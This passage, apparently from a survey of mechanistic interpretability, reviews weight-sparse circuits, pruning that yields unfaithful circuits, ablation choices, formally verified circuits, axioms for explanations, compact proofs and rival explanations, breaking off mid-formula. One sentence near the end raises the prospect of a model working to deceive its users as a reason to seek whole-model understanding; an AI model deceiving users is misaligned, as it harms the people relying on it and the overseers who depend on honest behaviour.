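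The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the quote circuit. The part described above has six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description omits 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, which add 1,217 edges. It also omits an attention layer that seems to amplify channel 1249. Gao and colleagues removed that layer and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested whether the layer was redundant. Zeroing the layer's contribution to the channel raised the loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing that contribution with a linear function of the earlier layer's raised the loss by only 0.0007.

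In preliminary work, they tried to extend such findings to a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside linear maps, called bridges, that translate its residual stream into the dense model's and back. They took a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel as if the string were single-quoted, and passed the change through a bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change for a task about colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents quote type in a form that can be changed through the bridge, but this doesn't show that it uses the same circuit as the sparse model.

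### Circuits the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale during a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Drori trained three sparse models and one dense one, each with two layers, on simple children's stories. The sparsest had one non-zero weight in 500. There were three tasks:

| Task | Example | Next token |
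|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
| Two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" |
| Questions | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the question task. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for the question task, an attention head reads a signal that is positive on question words such as "do" and negative on pronouns, and it attends more to earlier tokens. For example, if the signal is +1 on "do" and −1 on "you", and the head gives the earlier token a weight of 0.6 and the later one 0.4, then "do you" gives 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and "you do" gives −0.2. The head's output can therefore distinguish a question from a statement by word order.

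In earlier research, switching off parts of a network in a similar way had produced good performance on image tasks even when the network's weights were random and it had learned nothing. This gave Drori reason to suspect that pruning might build a circuit instead of finding one. Drori tested this with a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next token is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

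The number of possible circuits makes this less surprising. With 5,000 nodes to choose from, there are about $10^{30}$ sets of ten and $10^{78}$ sets of thirty, and gradient descent searches them for one that performs the task. The nonsense task also isn't entirely arbitrary, because the model represents the gender of names and pruning only had to connect it to the wrong words. Still, the result provides a baseline that circuit studies usually lack. A 30-node circuit for a real task of this kind would be weak evidence of a mechanism, since pruning can also find a circuit that small for a made-up task.

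Drori then compared what nodes do in the pruned and full models. In a circuit for the questions, one node written by the last MLP layer separates questions from other sentences, which helps predict the question mark. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question, so it can't help with that prediction. In a circuit for the two-name task, a node tracks the gender of the first name at the final token, but only after pruning. The difference is smaller in a third example, where the node is negative on female names after pruning and positive on male names before pruning, so male names have the higher activation in both cases.

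Pruning also changed attention. In the full model, one head attends from the end of the sentence to the name, as one would expect for choosing a pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the only values left in it are large on names and almost zero elsewhere. According to Drori, the full model couldn't have used this mechanism, so the circuit omits a crucial step.

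### Two rules that agree on the training prompts

In the two-name task, the pronoun should match the first name. But Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders, so a second rule gives the same answers:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" | "him" |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | "him" | "her" |

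The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mainly use the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 0.86 for the right pronoun. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts because they followed the second rule.

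No test on opposite-gender prompts could tell these circuits apart. Even so, the prompts alone don't explain the different results, because pruning that removed only what the model doesn't need would leave the model's own rule behind, whichever prompts it used. The model might contain a weak version of the second rule that the first normally overrides, which would fit the model's slightly lower score on same-gender prompts. If so, the pruned circuit would be a real but minor part of the model, mistaken for the whole mechanism. The variation between runs is a problem either way, because a researcher who pruned only once could have reported either rule.

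### Why the final normalisation favours small circuits

Drori traced part of the problem to the final normalisation. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains.

Suppose that 20 nodes in the full model each push the stream by 2 towards the correct token, and the stream's size is 10. Dividing the total push by that size gives a logit difference of 40/10 = 4, so the correct token has a probability of 0.98 against its rival. A circuit that keeps two of the 20 nodes has a total push of 4. If the stream's size stayed at 10, the logit difference would be 0.4 and the probability 0.60. But if pruning shrinks the size to 1, the logit difference is 4 again, and the circuit appears to account for the whole behaviour although it contains only a tenth of the push.

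Drori removed this advantage by recording the divisors from every normalisation in the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits needed for a given loss became much larger, so much of the original circuits' apparent compactness had come from amplification.

But freezing the divisors didn't reliably produce better circuits. Circuits found this way did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models, as hoped, but worse in the smaller one. Drori found this surprising and suggested luck may have played a part, because all 100 runs for a model and task shared one set of tuned pruning settings. The scale that Gao and colleagues fit to a circuit's logits could have the same effect as the smaller divisor. A fitted scale of 10 would turn a logit difference of 0.4 into 4 even with the normalisation frozen.

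### Zero, average, random or adversarial

Drori's circuits differ from OpenAI's in how they treat pruned nodes. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of those nodes with averages, whereas Drori mostly used zeros, because zeros gave much smaller circuits in nearly every comparison. One commenter on Drori's post was surprised by this, since their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. Zeros probably also make the normalisation problem worse, because a node held at its average still contributes to the size of the stream. Drori wrote that averages might, in hindsight, have given more faithful circuits, though those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

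The four findings therefore don't show that the quote circuit is wrong, but they weaken the argument that unusual states hurt performance much more often than they help. Although that claim is plausible for nodes chosen at random, pruning searches for sets of nodes whose removal improves performance, and Drori's runs show that it can find them.

Drori also stresses that the results concern the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. A sparse model might have clean mechanisms that a bad search misses. OpenAI's 16-fold difference in circuit size depends directly on pruning, and Drori recommends rechecking it with a method that extracts faithful circuits. The bracket prediction depends much less on pruning, because the predicted mistakes occurred in the full model.

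Developing a faithful method requires a way to measure faithfulness, and Drori's attempt at one was inconclusive. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly. But the missing nodes often fired on almost every input, and Drori suspects they act like constants that keep activations in their normal range. The neurons Yavuz found for capital-city questions behaved in much the same way. An explanation of a particular behaviour may not need to include such components.

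In another reply, a researcher who had seen similar problems when splitting a model's weights into components argued that ablating with zeros and ablating with averages share a flaw, because both ablate *everything* outside the circuit at once. With enough nodes to choose from, one can find important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. Suppose three nodes contribute to a logit difference: A adds 4, B subtracts 4 and C adds 2. A researcher proposes that C is the whole circuit.

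| Ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +2 |
| A and B | +2 |
| A only | −2 |
| B only | +6 |

The usual test compares the first two rows and gives the circuit a perfect score. In the reply, the commenter recommends ablating only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or adversarially. A random choice would land on one of the last two rows half the time. An adversarial search, in practice a second round of gradient descent that looks for the most damaging choice, would pick A alone and expose the problem. On this view, a node is irrelevant only if ablating it never changes the answer, regardless of which others are ablated. The commenter adds that this approach would remove the need to freeze the normalisation.

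An adversary can also reject a good explanation. If A and B cancel on every input, not just on this task's prompts, leaving both out is a fair simplification. Models contain components that constantly oppose one another, such as the counterweights described earlier. The reply mentions a related danger, that an adversary might exploit random noise in particular inputs. It limits this danger by making the adversary choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts.

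The adversary can choose inputs instead of nodes. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. On these inputs, the name circuit and a circuit for completing Python function documentation failed to behave like the model. Such a search would have caught Drori's bad circuits if it had included same-gender prompts.

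### Sparse models since the dispute

Later studies in 2026 have looked for kinds of sparsity that require less compute. Gao's short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes three easily confused properties. Activations are sparse when each unit fires only occasionally, and circuits are sparse when most units have no connection to most others. Sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits, but Gao calls the amount of compute needed for training terrible and considers the need to train a special model a downside of the method.

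In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made activations sparse but left the weights dense. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and only the eight most active fire at each token. Given automatic descriptions of the neurons, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activate a neuron, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well.

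They also traced why the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", to which it gives a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to retain 95% of that probability. Early neurons respond to particular words and to a character's hunger, and later ones promote verbs and then "eat" itself. Reversing the hunger neuron and multiplying it by five made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to retain 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

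Zero ablation is less of a worry in this model, because zero is the normal value of nearly every neuron. How the neurons were selected is a bigger concern, because Korznikov and colleagues added neurons to each circuit until it scored well on one prompt, then reported the score on the same prompt. Drori's results show how easily that kind of search succeeds. The circuit is also incomplete, since the model still gives "eat" about a fifth of its original probability when all 11 neurons are removed.

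Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start instead from an ordinary dense model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ becomes a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Fitting the two matrices required less than 1% of the text needed to train a transcoder of similar accuracy. They then chose circuits of these units by attribution and tested them on new prompts with mean ablation. In models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B, these circuits generally needed fewer connections than those built from transcoders.

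Ranking by attribution leaves less room for exploiting the test than learned switches do, and using new prompts reduces that risk further. But the scores compare each circuit with the approximated model, not the original. In the larger models, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix, so these circuits cover a single step of the computation. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where the errors built up enough to require further training.

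Sparsity imposed after training may not help in the same way. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights, but not its computation, more modular. Some evidence for models trained to be sparse doesn't rely on pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights in full models. For 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model and 10% in one of Drori's, they found a reliable short description of when the weight matters, compared with at most 1.5% in two dense models.

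## Proofs, axioms and rival explanations

Drori's pronoun circuits passed every test on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, but many of them failed when the names had the same gender. Any test on a sample of inputs can miss such failures. If a circuit matches the model on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from another source or to inputs chosen because they are unusual.

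A guarantee covers every input in a stated set. Suppose a model computes $2x + 10\max(0, x-0.9)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and a proposed circuit keeps only the $2x$. The circuit matches the model exactly at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, but at $x=1$ it is off by 1. We can find the largest possible error without testing any inputs, because $x-0.9$ is never more than 0.1, so the omitted term is never more than 1. Programs called neural network verifiers apply this method to whole networks. They compute the range of values each neuron can take over a set of inputs, and use those ranges to limit what the output can be.

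### Circuits with a proof of faithfulness

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to search for circuits. A verifier normally checks a single network, so they joined the full model and the circuit into one larger network and asked whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. They did this for two kinds of guarantee:

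- **Input robustness:** the circuit stays within $\delta$ of the model on every input in a region around some chosen examples, while the components outside the circuit are held at fixed values such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit stays within $\delta$ of the model on the chosen examples themselves, whatever values the outside components take, as long as some input in the region could produce them.

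The second guarantee addresses the problem that faithfulness scores depend on the replacement value. It covers a whole range of values instead of one.

A circuit that contains the entire model is trivially faithful, so the circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has six components and two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1. A outputs $y$, B and C both output $x$, D and E both output 1 when $x$ and $y$ differ and 0 otherwise, and F always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1 and 0 otherwise, so its output always equals $y$.

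| Faithful circuit | Standard it meets | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal: at least one component is essential | F can go |
| A, B, C | Locally minimal: no single component can go | B and C can go together |
| B, D | Subset-minimal: no group of components can go | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| A | Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit is smaller | Nothing |

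The basic search starts with the full model and considers each component once, removing it if the verifier can still prove the circuit faithful. For a network with 72 components, this takes 72 checks. Removing a later component can make an earlier one dispensable, so an exhaustive version repeats the pass until it can remove nothing more. The result is locally minimal, since the last pass tried to remove every remaining component and failed each time. This could take up to 2,628 checks for the same network. A binary search needs about seven, but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

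If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it, a single pass gives a stronger result: the circuit is subset-minimal. Monotonicity fails when two components cancel each other, because adding only one of them changes the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and activations from different inputs in the region can be combined freely. The last condition is hard to meet because neurons that receive the same input tend to vary together.

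They ran the search on four small image networks. For each circuit, they took three images, all from the same class if the task had classes, and let every pixel vary slightly. The table compares circuits from a search that tested only those three images with circuits that the verifier checked at every step.

| Task | Components | Size, tested on images | Share that were robust | Size, verified | Time, verified |
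|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The verified circuits were all robust, as verification requires, and only slightly larger than the unverified ones. The unverified search took less than a third of a second. But three images is a very small sample, and a search that also tested some slightly altered images might have closed part of the gap in robustness with much less computation than verification.

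The guarantees are also narrow. In the digit network, they cover changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Patching robustness in the photograph network required about 66 of the 72 filters, although circuits found with zeros or averages were just as large and usually not robust. The tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class, so a circuit can satisfy it and still choose a different class from the one the model chooses.

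The proofs cover faithfulness more fully than minimality. Only the exhaustive search is guaranteed to find a locally minimal circuit in general, but the experiments used the single pass, the binary search and a third method, which looks for small sets of components whose removal breaks the model. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such set, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits from the single pass reached this limit, so under that condition no smaller faithful circuit exists.

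None of the four networks is a transformer, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Language adds a difficulty because tokens don't vary continuously the way pixels do. One could slightly vary the vectors that represent the tokens, but most of the resulting inputs would not correspond to any text.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee about the search rather than the circuit. It uses randomised smoothing, which repeats an analysis on many randomly altered versions of its input and takes the most common result. This can certify, at a chosen confidence level, that a limited number of edits to the dataset wouldn't change which components the search selects. Such a guarantee would rule out a circuit that depends on a few odd examples, but the search could still reliably find the wrong circuit.

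### Axioms for a description

Like faithfulness scores, these guarantees don't test a description of what a circuit's components do. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms for testing such descriptions. The paper treats an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the model, where each step works on symbols that people can understand. Two translations connect the program to the model, one from activations to symbols and the other from symbols back to activations.

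The four main axioms come from two choices: whether to test one step or all the steps so far, and whether to compare intermediate results or final answers.

| | Compare the symbols at that point | Compare the model's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | *Component equivalence:* given the model's own previous state, the program's step gives the same result as the model's | *Component replaceability:* replacing that step of the model with the program's step doesn't change the answer |
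| **All steps so far** | *Prefix equivalence:* starting from the input, the program reaches the same state as the model | *Prefix replaceability:* replacing all those steps with the program's doesn't change the answer |

Each axiom must hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on a random input, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means a better explanation. Testing the steps separately isn't enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the program as a whole could be wrong on half of them. Causal scrubbing also tests descriptions, but it compares only outputs, whereas the equivalence axioms directly compare intermediate states.

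### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT, a problem in logic. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Setting $x_0$ to true and the other two to false satisfies both example clauses. There are five variables, so there are 32 possible assignments. The model has two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and correctly classifies 99.76% of new formulas as satisfiable or not.

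In the first block, attention at the end of each clause focuses on the clause's two literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). Palumbo and colleagues therefore described this block as a parser that turns the text into a list of clauses. When they read the clauses back from the activations, the list was correct for all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas, ignoring order within a clause. This gives a 95% upper limit on $\epsilon$ of 0.0000374. That limit is very low, but it is statistical and applies only to formulas generated in the same way.

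The second block does most of the computation, and attention patterns did not reveal how. Its MLP layer has 512 neurons, but only 34 have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 make "satisfiable" more likely. Their output weights are so large that one strongly active neuron is enough to produce that answer. The final step is therefore close to an OR over the 34 neurons.

To find out when each neuron fires, Palumbo and colleagues gave every formula 32 yes/no features, one for each assignment, recording whether that assignment satisfies the formula. They counted an activation above 0.5 as firing. They tried describing each neuron with an OR, such as "fires if assignment 3 or assignment 17 satisfies the formula", which fits the idea that the model tests assignments and outputs "satisfiable" if any of them works. But some neurons activate less when a particular assignment satisfies the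 formula, which an OR can't express, so the researchers also fitted decision trees, which can represent any combination of the features.

| Test of the second block (upper limits on $\epsilon$) | OR conditions | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Some neuron's on/off state is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Substituting the program changes the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, without amplifying the active neurons | 13.5% | 24.9% |

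The first row is a strict test, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. The trees do clearly better on it, but the simpler conditions reproduce the model's answers more often. One possible reason is that an OR can be true only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so the simple program never calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. The program also disagrees with the model at most 0.29% of the time, which is close to the model's own error rate of 0.24%. We would see this if the program solved nearly every formula correctly and disagreed only where the model makes a mistake. If so, it fails to reproduce the model's mistakes, as did the name circuits that were right when GPT-2 was wrong.

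The last row shows a drawback of treating neurons as on or off. Palumbo and colleagues had to set each active neuron to 2, well above the threshold for firing, because the substitution otherwise changed many answers. The model's answer therefore depends on how strongly the neurons fire as well as on which ones do. Still, the 34 neurons are among the clearest examples of neurons that jointly implement decision rules. The conditions under which they fire are explicit, their effect on the answer is known, and replacing them with the predictions of those conditions almost always preserves the answer.

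Whether an explanation satisfies the axioms depends on what counts as the same state. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a transformer that uses sines and cosines to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. When they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the explanation matched perfectly. When they instead rounded the states at one step to one decimal place, it never matched. The looser standard ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but it makes the equivalence axioms a weaker check on what happens inside the transformer.

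### Proofs that use the explanation

Researchers use axioms to test a description on samples, and a verifier to prove faithfulness without a description. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by using an explanation of a model to prove how accurate the model is.

In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so checking them all soon becomes impossible.

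The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. Given 60, 61, 62 and 63, for example, the head puts about 71% of its attention on 63.

Knowing this structure reduces the number of cases to check. For example, on the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the head's output is a weighted average over the four positions. So, roughly speaking, if the model correctly answers 40 when both filler numbers are 12 and when both are 7, it will also be right when one is 12 and the other is 7. A proof therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

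| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check inputs with up to three distinct numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs even less computation, but its guarantee is much weaker. The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". It gives the unexplained parts whatever values would hurt the model's performance most, rather than replacing them with zeros or averages.

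Even among proofs of similar length, better explanations gave stronger guarantees. One version of the third proof ignored the fact that some terms hardly vary with one of the numbers, and it guaranteed only 34.9%. Across the 151 models, the guarantee also tended to be tighter where the simplified account of attention was more accurate. An incorrect explanation here can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one, so the guarantee is a useful score for the explanation.

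The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors compound. Gross and colleagues could approximate the whole attention calculation with little error. But when they approximated each of its matrices and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors mostly don't combine like that, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why not.

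Later work has extended the idea more to other small models than to large ones. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the ways of reordering five objects. Its explanation of how they do this yielded shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations had, which is a quantitative reason to prefer it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes compact proofs in a general framework for judging explanations, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

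*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could, in principle, build such a proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes several layers using one shared dictionary of features. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after one layer, and the next layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor $K_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l.$$

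The formula shows why depth is a problem. If each of twelve layers could double an error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 41, even with no new errors.

### Many explanations that all pass

A proof or a good score does not show that an explanation is the only one. In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, A alone is a perfect circuit, and so are B and D together, although the two circuits share no components. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this is by training networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

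Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates.

One neuron can be read in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. We then have to read later neurons consistently with that choice, which is often possible.

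Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping in activations from other inputs, much as causal scrubbing does. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas on their list, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

No network had exactly one explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

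These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, because a circuit that contains a harmless extra neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. The circuits also only had to compute XOR after everything else was deleted, and Drori found that a subnetwork can do a task by itself in a way the full model doesn't. But stricter criteria don't remove the problem. Choosing the sparsest circuits still left several, and both algorithms passed the swapping test, which intervenes on the intact network.

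Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the familiar task of completing a sentence with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second one, penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every name right when the rest of the model was zeroed. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and still found good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

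Chen and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were a separate working mechanism, it should have kept working, unless those 96 connections are essential to it. The experiment is good evidence that many parts of GPT-2 *can* do the task in isolation, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses them all. Yavuz's test of neuron groups, which left the rest of the model running, did find separate groups that could each change an answer, mostly when the model was unsure.

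### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

These findings undermine the claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism for a behaviour when the only evidence is that it passed the usual tests. They also weaken the inference that components outside the circuit play no part. But the existence of other explanations doesn't change experimental results, such as a finding that changing a neuron changes the answer, or invalidate a proof that a model is at least 95% accurate.

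Having more than one explanation is also harmless in some cases. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there must be more than one, because an explanation depends on its level of detail. "The model tries out assignments" and a list of 34 neurons with their conditions are both correct accounts of the 2-SAT model. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level, that make incompatible claims.

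Even then, one can reply that an explanation only needs to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make identical predictions. On this view, a circuit is a good explanation if it helps people predict or control the model. OpenAI's account of bracket counting met that standard by predicting that the model would fail on long lists, and would still meet it if someone found a second account that made the same prediction.

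*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts much of this reply but argues that usefulness also needs careful testing. The title refers to a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to human emotions because the analysis did not correct for its many comparisons. Several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on such networks for comparison, stating in advance which questions an explanation should answer, and reporting all the explanations that answer them equally well.

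More varied experiments can shorten that list. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy the same signal, and the output is on if either is active. Each neuron is sufficient by itself, and "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Removing the neurons both separately and together shows that both explanations are wrong about the intact network and that "A or B" is right. It also matters whether an experiment disrupts components or restores them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that disrupting such components one at a time misses them, while restoring them one at a time finds both.

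The remaining rival explanations matter more if they make different predictions about inputs that someone cares about. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when looking for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Drori's two pronoun rules were not interchangeable either, because they disagree whenever the two names have the same gender.

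## What verified circuits say about understanding a whole model

Nearly all the circuits described so far explain one behaviour, on inputs that researchers chose because they produce it. It is tempting to think that enough of these circuits would add up to an understanding of the whole model. Whether they would depends on which of four claims one has in mind. They run here from weakest to strongest:

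| Claim | What it requires | A case that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Some neurons follow rules | For each neuron, a tested condition, a push towards an output, and evidence that the output depends on it | The 34 neurons in the 2-SAT transformer |
| One task's circuit is understood | Every step from input to output, with descriptions that survive substitution, on all the task's inputs | The quote circuit |
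| One layer is understood | What the layer adds on any input, including the contribution of neurons nobody has described | The last MLP layer of the 2-SAT transformer |
| The model is understood | All the layers and how they interact, on every input | Networks with a few dozen parameters |

The 2-SAT transformer does only one task, so describing the 34 neurons that affect its answer nearly describes its last MLP layer. In a language model, the components of a circuit are usually also used for other tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the quote circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and that the circuit uses nine of them. Prompts about quotation marks can't show what the other 32 do.

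Studying one neuron is enough to show that a model contains a neuron that promotes " an", but showing that *nothing* in a model works to deceive its users requires accounting for every component. A hundred verified circuits wouldn't rule out deception unless someone also showed that the rest of the model can't produce it.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggested that we could also end up with many explanations that each hold on a small part of the data and none that holds everywhere. The BERT unit whose apparent trigger changed with the dataset shows how this could happen. We would then need to know which explanation applies to a new input, and it might be that none does.

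### Counting what has been explained

In GPT-2 Small, Balogh identifies 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer. That is 0.9% of the layer and 0.07% of the 36,864 MLP neurons across the model's 12 layers. Balogh calls the layer's other neurons opaque and compares the layer to software with public control flow and an encrypted database.

Counting neurons treats them all as equally important, and other measures give very different figures:

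| Measure | Neurons counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons in the model | 27 | 0.07% |
| Neurons in the last MLP layer | 27 | 0.9% |
| Size of the layer's output when neuron 2123 fires strongly | 20 | 81% |
| Rise in perplexity when zeroed, compared with zeroing the whole layer | 20 | about 12% |

The last figure is rough because it combines results from Balogh's two papers, but the last two rows still differ greatly. Most of the 81% comes from the five neurons that always push the same few common words, and GPT-2 predicts text almost as well without them. Someone who reported only output size could say that the named neurons explain most of what the layer does on these tokens.

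Balogh also reports that no earlier layer has a comparable structure, based on how often pairs of neurons fire together. This is measured as the number of tokens on which both neurons fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The highest value is 0.998 in the last layer and 0.384 in the others. But an automatic search chose the neurons in the earlier layers, and when Balogh ran the same search on the last layer, the highest value was only 0.123. Because the search missed the structure known to exist in the last layer, it is poor evidence that other layers have none. We also don't know whether larger models have a counterpart, since Balogh tested only the neurons with the same index numbers in those models.

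Another weakness of perplexity and average loss as measures of coverage is that rare behaviour barely affects them. If an explanation omits a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million, and the omission raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. GPT-2 Small's average loss on Balogh's text is about 3.46, so the explanation would still match the model's loss to within a thousandth of a percent.

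### Explaining single weights on all the training text

Researchers can avoid depending on a particular task by starting with a component and studying what it does across all the model's training data. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this for individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the method in the full paper.

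In one method, researchers set a single weight to zero, run the model on text from its training distribution, and record how much the prediction changes at each token. A language model then uses the most affected passages to write 100 candidate conditions as short Python functions. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the chosen condition is that the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a condition, they zero the weight everywhere except where the condition holds. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where condition $f$ holds, then

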